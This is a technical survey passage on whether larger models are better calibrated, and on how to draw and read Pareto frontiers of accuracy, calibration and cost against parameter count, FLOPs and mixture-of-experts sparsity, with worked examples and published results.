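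Ou and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be better calibrated. They compared Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion, on trivia, school mathematics and programming. The larger models were generally more accurate and had lower average uncertainty. One measure of uncertainty was semantic entropy, which is how spread out a model's sampled answers are when grouped by meaning.

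Lower uncertainty and higher accuracy don't show that a model is better calibrated. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while confidence rises from 55% to 80%, the model is more accurate but worse calibrated.

Ou and colleagues also measured ECE, with mixed results. The table compares the two Llama models, which reasoned before answering, on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems). Ou and colleagues based their conclusion about size on these four measures. EigV and NumSet are further measures of agreement between answers, and BSDetector combines agreement with the model's judgement of its own answer.

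| Measure | GSM8K, 1 billion | GSM8K, 3 billion | HumanEval, 1 billion | HumanEval, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.059 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.306 |
| EigV | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.277 | 0.316 |
| NumSet | 0.174 | 0.121 | 0.260 | 0.296 |
| BSDetector | 0.171 | 0.130 | 0.207 | 0.117 |

The larger model had a higher ECE in five of the eight comparisons, although some of the differences on HumanEval are small enough to be noise. Ranking improved more clearly on GSM8K, where the larger model's AUROC was 8 to 18 points higher on all four measures. These data support the claim that the larger Llama model ranked its mathematics answers better, but not a general claim about calibration.

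Hager and colleagues concluded the opposite, that larger models tend to be worse calibrated when accuracy is equal. They tested three models from different developers: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). To equalise accuracy on MMLU-Pro, they kept only the questions that all three models got right (780) or all three got wrong (656). Every model then had an accuracy of 54.3%, and the Brier score got worse as model size increased.

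Comparing three models from three families can't separate the effect of size from that of their other differences. The selection of questions is also a problem because, as Hager and colleagues acknowledge, it probably keeps only the easiest and hardest. It also affects the models differently, removing right answers from the strongest model and wrong answers from the weakest. Phi-4's accuracy falls from 68.0% on all the questions to 54.3% on the selected ones, while Llama's rises from 36.6%. On all the questions, the order of the models' Brier scores was reversed. For probes that read the activations after the answer, the scores were 0.423 for Llama, 0.387 for Gemma and 0.265 for Phi-4, so the largest model did best.

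The probes' training may explain the result at equal accuracy. Hager and colleagues trained them on easy questions, which a stronger model nearly always gets right, so its probe has few mistakes to learn from. Adding accuracy and ECE again gives a rough average confidence, which is 0.82 for Llama, 0.93 for Gemma and 0.94 for Phi-4. At equal accuracy, the more overconfident model will usually have the worse Brier score, and the order of the models by average confidence matches their order by Brier score.

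Another experiment fits this explanation. Hager and colleagues trained other probes while randomly switching off parts of the language model, which made the model less accurate and gave the probes more errors to learn from. With these probes, the Brier score no longer rose consistently with model size.

Unlike Ou and colleagues' comparison, this one involves a real shift, from easy questions to hard ones, and calibration became much worse. The ordinary probe for Phi-4 had an ECE of 0.008 on a test of easy science questions, 0.261 on MMLU-Pro and 0.399 on GPQA Diamond.

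A decisive test would need several sizes from one family, with the same training data and post-training, and with confidence measured in the same way. It would also need test sets at many levels of difficulty, including some unlike the data used for recalibration. For each size, one could plot average confidence against accuracy across the test sets. If a model can detect questions it is likely to get wrong, its average confidence should fall as its accuracy falls. By the rough estimate from Shen's data, the accuracy of the largest Qwen2.5 model falls by 13 points between ARC and TruthfulQA, but its average confidence falls by only about 3. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy falls by 16 points and confidence doesn't fall.

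With enough test sets, one could compare models of different sizes at the same accuracy by reading values off these curves, without selecting questions based on how the models answered them. Each test set would need thousands of questions.

### The entropy of generated text

A story or an encyclopedia article isn't simply right or wrong, so Cao and colleagues compare two averages. One is the model's loss on human text, the average of −log(p) over the tokens that people wrote, which measures how uncertain the model ought to be. The other is the model's entropy, the average of −log(p) over the tokens it generates, which measures how uncertain it is as it writes. If the two are equal, the model is entropy calibrated. The text tends to become incoherent if entropy is too high and repetitive if it is too low.

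The tested models had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text got longer. A model is trained to predict the next token of human text, but during generation it predicts from its own output, where mistakes lead to further mistakes. In this sense, the model creates its own distribution shift, even if the prompt is ordinary.

Cao and colleagues measured the gap between entropy and loss in four families of base models (models without instruction tuning) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems. The gap was roughly a power of model size. On Wikipedia passages and stories, the exponent was around 0 for the older families (Llama 2 and Pythia) and −0.13 for the newer ones (Llama 3 and Qwen2.5). On code, it was around −0.2 for the older families and −0.35 for the newer ones.

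The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. Over that range, an exponent of −0.13 would roughly halve the gap, −0.35 would cut it by more than 80%, and 0 would leave it unchanged.

To explain why prose improves so slowly, Cao and colleagues use a simple model of rare words. Suppose that the word of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. A large α means that rare words make up little of the text, and an α close to 1 means that they make up a lot. A language model that has seen a word only once has little idea what should follow it, so if it generates that word, the rest of the text may go wrong. After training on m words, the chance of generating such a word at each step is proportional to

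m^(1/α − 1).

Ten times as much data cuts this chance by 54% when α = 1.5, but by only 19% when α = 1.1, because the extra data then add new rare words almost as fast as they make the old ones familiar. Real models also learn phrases and ideas, but the same argument applies if rare ideas are as common as rare words.

The measured values of α were 0.918 for Wikipedia, 1.114 for stories and 1.5 for code. They predict exponents of 0.089, −0.10 and −0.33, which are fairly close to the measured exponents. With an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold reduction in calibration error would take 10¹⁰ times as much data.

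This is suggestive, but three datasets are very few for establishing a link between word frequencies and calibration. The theory also concerns the amount of data, while the experiment varied model size. Cao and colleagues connect the two by assuming that they grow in proportion. Pythia's models were all trained on the same amount of data, so the theory predicts that their calibration won't change with size, yet it improved on code. Larger models may learn more from a word they have seen once, which the theory leaves out.

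A smaller study of creative writing also found little evidence that size helps. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) compared the variety of stories from four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with that of stories people wrote from the same prompts. Larger models matched people slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.40 and a p-value of 0.60. But with only four models, even a perfect ordering by size would have had a p-value of about 0.08, so the study had almost no chance of detecting a trend.

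### Post-training

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, changes calibration without changing the parameter count. Kadavath and colleagues reported an early case in 2022. Their models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and calibration improved with size. A model further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. The researchers also trained models to predict whether their own answers would be correct. The predictions partly generalised to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated there.

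Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered the entropy of generated text. This removed the excess entropy in the base models, but it also raised the loss on human text, and in the largest models entropy ended up too low. Instruction tuning had a stronger effect on larger Qwen2.5 models, but this pattern was not consistent across families. If a developer's post-training affects models of different sizes differently, a calibration trend among the post-trained models may not exist among the base models. Garces Arias and colleagues found no significant difference in calibration between base and instruction-tuned models, but they tested only two of each, all from different families.

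Finlay and colleagues give the clearest recent evidence about reasoning models. They started with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters that had learned to state a confidence in a fixed format. They trained these models with different rewards on mathematics problems, then tested them on new mathematics problems and on GPQA Diamond, TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA.

One version was rewarded only for correct answers. Another used CALIBER, which asks for two confidences. Before the model reasons, it states how likely it is to solve the problem, and the target is the share of its sampled attempts that succeed. After answering, it states how likely that particular answer is to be right, and the target is 1 or 0. Each confidence p earns a reward of 1 − (p − target)², which is based on the Brier score. The table shows ECE for the stated confidence, which for CALIBER is the one after the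 answer:

| Test | 7B, before | 7B, correctness only | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, before | 30B, correctness only | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematics problems | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

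Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse on every test, and much worse on GPQA. After this training, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.99 on all four tests, although its accuracy ranges from 83% on mathematics to 5% on SimpleQA. The model apparently learned to state nearly complete confidence whatever the question, as one would expect if confidence has no effect on the reward.

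The last three tests involve a real shift from the mathematics used in training, although the models may have seen similar questions in pretraining. CALIBER improved calibration on all three. The 7-billion-parameter model with CALIBER was also better calibrated on every test than the 30-billion-parameter model before this training, so here the training objective mattered more than the difference in size. However, the two models have different architectures, and the larger one is less accurate on TriviaQA, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

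Calibration on the mathematics problems poorly predicted calibration on the shifted tests. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the two confidences, the 7-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower ECE than with CALIBER on mathematics (0.024 against 0.028), but a higher one on all three shifted tests, including SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296). With another method, which elicited confidence only before the reasoning, the larger model had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508 on mathematics. Its confidence was close to its average accuracy on those problems but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With the same method, its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.756.

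Even CALIBER left a large calibration error on SimpleQA. Both models answered about 5% of the questions correctly, but average confidence was roughly 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger.

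## Drawing and reading a Pareto frontier over parameter count

In a set of a few dozen models of different sizes, most usually perform worse than some smaller model. The rest form the Pareto frontier. They are easy to find, but inferring the effect of size from them is harder, because luck, the choice of models and differences in training all affect which models are on the frontier.

### Dominance

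One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and strictly better on at least one. Higher accuracy, fewer parameters and lower ECE count as better. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model in the comparison dominates. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) states this definition formally and proves that any finite set of models has exactly one frontier.

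Some papers use looser definitions. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021), a Google study of how researchers report model costs, calls a model Pareto efficient if it has the lowest cost among models of similar quality or the highest quality among models of similar cost. Under this definition, a huge model could qualify just because no other model is close to it in size, even if a much smaller one is more accurate.

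For two measures, such as parameter count and accuracy, the procedure is:

1. Sort the models from smallest to largest. If two have the same size, put the more accurate one first.
2. Keep the first model.
3. Go down the list and keep each model that is more accurate than every model before it.

(If two models tie exactly on both measures, neither dominates the other, so both belong on the frontier if either does. The procedure keeps only the first.)

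With three or more measures, finding the frontier means comparing every pair of models and removing any model that another dominates. A single sorted pass isn't enough, because a larger and less accurate model may still be better calibrated. A computer can compare all the pairs almost instantly, since six models make 15 pairs and 80 make 3,160.

### A worked example

Here are six invented image classifiers. GFLOPs are billions of floating-point operations, and accuracy and ECE are both under shift.

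| Model | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs per input | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 4 | 50% | 12% |
| B | 87 | 4.4 | 55% | 9% |
| C (reuses the same weights in several layers) | 60 | 40 | 58% | 8% |
| D (dense) | 300 | 60 | 64% | 6% |
| E (sparse) | 900 | 15 | 63% | 7% |
| F (ensemble of four copies of B's design) | 348 | 17.6 | 59% | 5% |

For parameters and accuracy, the sorted list gives:

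| Model | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | Best accuracy among smaller models | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 50% | none | yes |
| C | 60 | 58% | 50% | yes |
| B | 87 | 55% | 58% | no |
| D | 300 | 64% | 58% | yes |
| F | 348 | 59% | 64% | no |
| E | 900 | 63% | 64% | no |

The frontier is A, C and D.

Adding ECE as a third measure expands the frontier to A, C, D and F. F joins because it has the lowest ECE of the six, so no other model can dominate it. A, C and D stay because no model dominated them on the first two measures and none ties with them. B and E stay off because C is smaller, more accurate and better calibrated than B, and D beats E on all three measures.

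Replacing parameters with GFLOPs changes the order of the list:

| Model | GFLOPs per input | Accuracy | Best accuracy among cheaper models | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50% | none | yes |
| B | 4.4 | 55% | 50% | yes |
| E | 15 | 63% | 55% | yes |
| F | 17.6 | 59% | 63% | no |
| C | 40 | 58% | 63% | no |
| D | 60 | 64% | 63% | yes |

The frontier is now A, B, E and D. E has the most parameters but uses few of them for each input, while C stores few parameters but uses them repeatedly.

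If the models are compared on all four measures, all six are on the frontier. Adding a measure can remove a model from the frontier only by breaking an exact tie, so a frontier over many measures excludes very few models.

A plot of the frontier should have steps instead of sloping lines between the models. A straight line from C to D passes through about 61.5% at 200 million parameters, but someone limited to that size can get only C's 58%. The plot should also include the models off the frontier. E misses the first frontier by one point and F by five, and a plot of the frontier alone doesn't show that difference.

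### What the parameter axis is good for

Parameter count is exact and doesn't depend on hardware, and anyone can get it from an open model's published files without running the model. Speed and peak memory use vary with the machine and the software, and Dehghani and colleagues note that even programming skill can affect some cost indicators.

Parameter count also determines how much storage the weights need. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so D's weights fill 0.6 GB and E's fill 1.8 GB on any device. For a sparse model, storage depends on the total parameter count.

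Total parameter count also seems to be a better guide than active parameter count to how many facts a sparse language model knows. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on obscure facts and compared their scores with the logarithm of their size. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%.

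Within one model family, most cost indicators rise together, so parameter count can often stand in for the others, but it is a poor substitute for compute or speed when comparing different designs.

### A frontier of 80 language models

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) drew a frontier of this kind for 80 base language models. The models were tested on recently published text to reduce the chance that it was in their training data. The July 2026 test set has 7,000 samples in 14 categories, including news, fiction, scientific papers and code.

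The score is a compression rate. A program can use a language model's predictions to compress text, and it needs −log₂(p) bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. The compression rate is the total number of bits as a percentage of the text's original size, so lower is better. It is the model's negative log-likelihood in different units. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the rate comparable across models that split text into tokens differently.

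Twenty of the 80 models are on the frontier, with sizes from 0.135 to 31.3 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to these 20:

compression rate = 3.244 × P^(−0.304) + 5.016,

where P is the total parameter count in billions and the result is a percentage. At 1 billion parameters the curve gives 3.244 + 5.016 = 8.26%, or about 0.66 bits per byte of text. At 10 billion it gives 3.244 × 0.497 + 5.016 = 6.63%. Using the wrong units would be obvious here. With P in millions, a 1-billion-parameter model would get 5.41%, but the best of the 80 models only reaches about 6%.

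Each tenfold increase in parameters roughly halves the curve's distance to 5.016%, the limit it approaches at very large sizes. That limit is extrapolated, and Tan and colleagues caution that it may change as they test new models.

They also fitted the same type of curve to all 80 models:

| Models in the fit | Rate at 1 billion | Rate at 10 billion | Limit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 8.53% | 6.97% | 5.328% | 0.915 |
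| The 20 on the frontier | 8.26% | 6.63% | 5.016% | 0.992 |

Fitting the curve to only the frontier models lowers it, because it then describes the best available model at each size instead of a typical one. A typical model scores 6.97% at 10 billion parameters, and the frontier curve reaches that score at about 5.3 billion. Choosing the best model at a given size therefore improves the score about as much as doubling the size of a typical one.

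The higher R² is partly an artefact of the selection. Each frontier model has a better score than every smaller model, so the scores must fall as parameter count rises, and a smooth falling curve will usually fit them well. The frontier leaves out the models that would have weakened the fit, such as Gravity-16B, whose average score of 7.14% is slightly worse than the 7.12% of RWKV7-2.9B, a model with less than a fifth of its parameters.

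The number of models on the frontier is better evidence of a relationship between size and score. If the two were unrelated, the k-th smallest model would have a 1 in k chance of beating all the smaller ones. The expected number on the frontier would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/80, or about 5, but the actual number is 20. *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025) found 12 of 71 base models on a similar frontier, where about 5 would also be expected by chance. In both collections, larger models tend to do better, though this doesn't show why.

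Extrapolating a frontier fit can give absurd results. For encyclopedia articles, the curve for all 80 models starts worse than the frontier curve but has a lower limit (5.755% against 6.661%). The two curves cross at around 190 billion parameters, beyond which the best models would do worse than typical ones.

A model can be on the frontier and still perform poorly. The smallest model in a comparison is on it unless another of the same size does better. SmolLM2-135M is on the frontier of Uncheatable Eval, but its average score, 11.15%, is the worst of all 80 models.

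### Lucky scores

A model can appear on the measured frontier by chance. Suppose ten models of different sizes all have a true accuracy of 60% under shift, and we test them on 1,000 images. The true frontier contains only the smallest model. But each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 62.4% on average. By the 1-in-k rule, about three models will be on the measured frontier, so larger models will seem more accurate.

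If the models find the same images hard, their errors are correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the best model's average advantage from 2.4 points to 1.7. It wouldn't reduce the number of models on the frontier, because their order would still be random.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much this kind of selection inflates the top score on 14 language-model benchmarks. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The largest was for a test with only 50 tasks and 81 models. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

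Each model on the frontier has the best measured score of any model up to its size. Where models perform similarly, most scores on the frontier are therefore likely to be too high, because choosing the best score favors models whose scores were raised by random error. The smallest model is an exception, because it is on the frontier whatever its score.

Even within one model family, a larger model can be on the frontier because of a meaningless difference in accuracy. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested two open OpenAI models on questions about Indian financial regulation. GPT-OSS 120B got 77.1% right and GPT-OSS 20B got 76.8%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.912). If these were the only two models, both would be on the frontier, and having six times the parameters would seem to improve accuracy slightly.

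A simple remedy is to choose the frontier using half of the test examples and report the models' scores on the other half. This removes selection bias from the reported scores, though each half gives noisier estimates than the full set. More test data also helps, but halving the expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks, according to Xu and colleagues.

### The probability of being on the frontier

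The resampling that gives confidence intervals for accuracy, which statisticians call the bootstrap, can also show how secure each model's place is:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original examples, with replacement, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all.
2. Use the same draw to recompute every model's accuracy. Parameter counts don't change.
3. Build the frontier again by the same rule.
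4. Repeat this thousands of times, and record how often each model is on the frontier.

Every model is scored on the same draw of test examples so that an unusually easy draw raises all the scores together and isn't mistaken for a difference between models.

Suppose the six invented models are tested on 1,000 images, and for any two models, exactly one is right on 200 of the images. A, C and D are then on the frontier by parameters and accuracy in practically every resample. E joins them in about 23% of resamples, because its accuracy is only one point below D's, and B joins in about 2%. With 10,000 images and the same rate of disagreement, E joins in only about 1%.

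Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, recomputed the Pareto frontier in 10,000 resamples for six versions of Qwen3-8B. They had shortened the model's reasoning in different ways, so they measured cost by average reasoning length instead of parameter count. On a test of refusing harmful requests, the two versions on the original frontier stayed on it in 91.2% and 99.8% of resamples. But other versions often joined them, so the frontier consisted of exactly those two in only 30.8% of resamples. Individual versions can therefore have a fairly secure place on a frontier even when its full membership is uncertain.

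The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for models that are nearly tied. If two models are equally good, the larger has about a 50% chance of scoring higher on a new test. But the bootstrap resamples the original test scores, so if the larger model scored higher there by chance, it will also score higher in most resamples. For an exact tie, the bootstrap's estimate of that 50% chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

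Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing smaller resamples, which makes the original gap between two models smaller relative to the noise. For a 500-task test, their rule gives resamples of 268 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-place model came first in 26.4%.

Resampling the test examples captures only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of examples. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) recomputes its frontiers on 10,000 resamples but notes that its six models and four benchmarks stay fixed, so its intervals don't show how the frontiers would change with other model families or kinds of task. The intervals also leave out differences between training runs, which can be large under distribution shift.

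### Families, dates and gaps

A strong model family can make size look more or less important than it is. Tan and colleagues' frontier can be reconstructed only approximately from their table of average scores, because they built the frontier from scores that give more weight to categories with more text. All six models in the RWKV7 family are on the reconstructed frontier and make up almost a third of it. These are recurrent models, which read text in sequence and summarise it in a memory of fixed size.

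The RWKV7 family's advantage depends on the length of the text. The main test cuts each sample to at most 3,584 tokens. In a separate test on scientific papers, the compression rate of the 7.2-billion-parameter RWKV7 model was 0.07 percentage points better than Qwen3-8B's near the beginning of a document, but 0.37 points worse between 16 and 32 kilobytes in. On longer texts, some RWKV7 models would probably drop off the frontier.

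At the large end, differences between families are bigger than the improvement along the frontier. From RWKV7's 13.3-billion-parameter model to Gemma 4 31B, the average compression rate falls from 6.31% to 6.00%. But among models with 31 to 33 billion parameters, it ranges from 6.00% to 6.88%. The last 0.31 points of improvement could therefore come from how Google trained Gemma 4 rather than its size.

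Gaps in the available sizes can mislead too. None of the 80 models has between 16.2 and 24.0 billion parameters. The reconstructed frontier is nearly flat across this gap, going from 6.31% at 13.3 billion to 6.28% at 24.0 billion, because it passes from an unusually strong model to one from another family. Extra parameters still helped within the Gemma 3 family, where the score improved from 6.57% at 12 billion to 6.30% at 27 billion. Similarly, the frontier ends at 31.3 billion because the six larger models all did worse than Gemma 4 31B, and the largest of those has only 36.2 billion. Tan and colleagues did not test any of the open models with more than a trillion parameters.

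Release date is another confounder. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that newer families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. In Li's analysis of open models, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a fixed parameter count. If the larger models in a comparison are also newer, some of that progress will look like an effect of size on the frontier.

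Statistical models can remove some of these effects. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives each model family its own hidden efficiency, so that a family's general strength doesn't count as an effect of size. *AI Cartography* (2026) controls for who submitted a model to a leaderboard and how they deployed it. With these controls, larger models still had better general ability, but size had a negligible effect on several more specific abilities. Such methods correct only for differences that researchers have measured or modelled.

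The frontier therefore helps a buyer decide which of these models to consider at a given size, but it doesn't show a developer what would happen if a model had more parameters. Among the six invented models, going from C to D along the frontier adds 240 million parameters and 6 points of accuracy, but it also replaces shared weights with ordinary ones, so the gain may not come from the parameters. Only the comparison between B and F keeps the design fixed, with four copies doing 4 points better than one, and neither of those models is on the frontier for parameters and accuracy.

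### Models with undisclosed sizes

Many leading developers don't publish parameter counts, so their models have no definite place on the plot. Li's method estimates a model's size from the number of obscure facts it can recall. The reasoning is that a model can derive the answer to a mathematics problem but has to store a fact such as the founding year of a small museum, and storage takes parameters.

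Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. A line fitted to the scores of 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, rises about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The estimated size of a closed model is the parameter count at which this line gives the model's score. Because the line is logarithmic in parameter count, 5 extra points double the estimate.

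Li checked the method by leaving out each open model in turn and estimating its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 either side of the estimate. In the worst cases, the method put Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

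Refusals are a likely cause of some underestimates, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Without extended reasoning, the estimates are about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not a smaller model. The largest estimates are mostly extrapolation, since only two of the sizes used for calibration are around a trillion parameters or more.

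The estimates have also changed a lot with the scoring rules. Li's first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the code replaced negative scores at each level with zero, although the paper said it didn't, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which Sturb and LawrenceC did not consider reliable either. Li's revised version, which no longer subtracts points for wrong answers, gives 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

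A closed model should therefore appear on the plot as a horizontal bar covering its interval. Suppose the open frontier has a 100-billion-parameter model with 70% accuracy and a 400-billion-parameter model with 76%. A closed model scores 74% and has an estimated 250 billion parameters, with an interval from 78 to 800 billion. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the closed model has about a 75% chance of having fewer than 400 billion parameters, which would put it on the frontier. It has about a 10% chance of having fewer than 100 billion, which would also remove the smaller open model from the frontier.

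Estimated sizes of closed models should not be used to fit a curve of performance against size. The estimates come from a test score, so a model that answers more factual questions correctly gets a larger estimate. If the accuracy test also depends on factual knowledge, the closed models will tend to follow the size trend whatever their real sizes are.

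## Counting compute and speed

A parameter count gives the number of weights a model stores, but not how many times it uses each one. Dehghani and colleagues argued in 2021 that which model looks more efficient often depends on the measure used, and that parameter count is the most misleading measure to use alone. Some of their examples follow from arithmetic and hold for any model. Others depend on hardware and software, but later measurements mostly agree with them.

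### Equal parameters, unequal work

A vision transformer puts every square of an image, or patch, through the same weights, so smaller patches mean more work. Dehghani and colleagues measured this for ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, on images of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Patch size (pixels) | Sequence length | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs per image | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
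| 8 × 8 | 785 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 × 16 | 197 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 × 32 | 50 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 × 64 | 17 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

From the top row to the bottom, parameters rise by 10%, but computation falls by a factor of 84 and time by a factor of 65. The extra parameters are in the layer that takes the raw pixels as input, which has 768 weights for each number in a patch. An 8 by 8 patch in three colours contains 192 numbers, and a 64 by 64 patch contains 12,288.

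The factor of 84 probably slightly overstates how much more compute the smallest patches need. Because 224 isn't a multiple of 64, only nine whole 64-pixel patches fit in the image. With the one extra token the model adds, they make a sequence of 10, which would need about 0.93 GFLOPs, while the listed length of 17 would need about 1.6. The last model therefore seems not to have processed the edges of the image. With 17 tokens, the factor would be about 49.

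These figures also count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation (86.6 million parameters × 197 tokens is about 17 billion). The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D counts them as two. Comparing FLOPs from different papers without checking which convention each uses can introduce a factor-of-two error.

Image resolution, like patch size, affects how much compute a model needs. In *Vision Transformers in 2022*, Huynh (2022) used a similar 87-million-parameter model with 16-pixel patches on images of 384 by 384 pixels. The model needed 55.5 GFLOPs, about three times the figure in the table.

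Sharing weights between layers reduces the parameter count without reducing the computation. The 12 layers of ViT-Base hold about 85 million parameters. If they all used one set of weights, they would hold about 7 million, but every patch would still pass through 12 layers. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of the Universal Transformer, a language model that applies the same layer repeatedly. It was close to the frontier for quality against parameter count but did much worse for quality against FLOPs, because a model that shares weights needs more computation than an ordinary transformer with the same parameter count.

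A language model's input embedding table adds many parameters but almost no compute, because the model looks up only one row of the table for each token it reads. One small model in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries with 320 numbers each, so the table holds 41 million parameters, of which each token uses 320. The model has a separate output table of the same size, which takes far more compute because predicting the next token requires computing a score for every entry.

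Gemma 4 E2B's "effective" parameter count leaves out its per-layer embeddings, which are lookup tables. Treating these parameters like the others can make a comparison between models unfair. ByT5, a language model that reads bytes instead of word fragments, needs almost no vocabulary table. Its developers enlarged the rest of the network to match an ordinary model's parameter count, and this made ByT5 substantially slower.

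### Total and active parameters

In a mixture of experts, some layers have several feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. For each token, a small router scores the experts, runs the k highest-scoring ones, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them per token, with two of eight experts active in each layer. A token therefore takes about 26 GFLOPs, counting multiplications and additions separately, compared with 94 for a dense model of the same total size. All 47 billion parameters still have to be in memory.

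Mixture-of-experts models are now common. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with 3.8 billion active parameters, needs about 7.6 GFLOPs per token, roughly a third as many as the dense 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

Active parameter counts from different papers may not be comparable. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* counts both vocabulary tables, which hold 82 million of the 108 million active parameters in its smallest mixture-of-experts model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) counts only weights in the experts the router chooses, leaving out attention, embeddings and any experts that are always on.

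Active and total parameter counts are both informative about performance. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 language models with 10 to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion in total. They kept the number of active feed-forward parameters fixed by using smaller experts when they activated more of them, for example four experts that were each a quarter the size of the dense block. They then added inactive experts until the total feed-forward parameters were 128 times the active ones. At every active size, loss on held-out text kept falling as the total grew.

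The gain seems to have come from the extra stored parameters, since splitting a dense block into smaller pieces that all stayed active made the loss worse. The best size for an expert depended on the number of active parameters. With 50 million active parameters, the best experts were a quarter to half the size of the dense block, and with 300 million they were an eighth or smaller. Changing the total number of parameters barely changed these sizes.

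Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, compared a mixture of experts with two dense models, one matched on active parameters and one on total parameters. All three trained on the same short stories, with three runs each:

| Model | Total parameters (millions) | Active parameters (millions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, matched on active | 14.89 | 14.89 | 1.655 |
| Mixture of experts | 21.06 | 14.77 | 1.579 |
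| Dense, matched on total | 21.06 | 21.06 | 1.561 |

The mixture of experts gets about 80% of the benefit of going from a dense model with 15 million parameters to one with 21 million, without using more parameters per token than the smaller one. Some of this benefit may come from its smaller vocabulary table, which takes up 7.68 million parameters, compared with 9.60 million in the smaller dense model. This leaves the mixture about a third more active parameters for the rest of the network.

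A mixture of experts also needs enough data to train all its experts. In *Slicing and Dicing*, the mixtures with 10 and 20 million active parameters performed worse than dense models until the researchers trained them on 20 and 5 times as much data, respectively. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) likewise finds that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data. Wael's similarly small mixture of experts outperformed a dense model, perhaps because simple stories take less data to learn.

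In Li's tests on obscure facts, total parameter count predicted scores better than active parameter count. Mixtures of experts scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher than dense models with the same total count and, according to the fitted lines, about 20 points higher than dense models with the same active count. Reasoning may depend more on active parameters. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a comparison of sparse and dense models with equal pretraining performance. After fine-tuning, the sparse models did better on knowledge-heavy tasks and worse on reasoning tasks.

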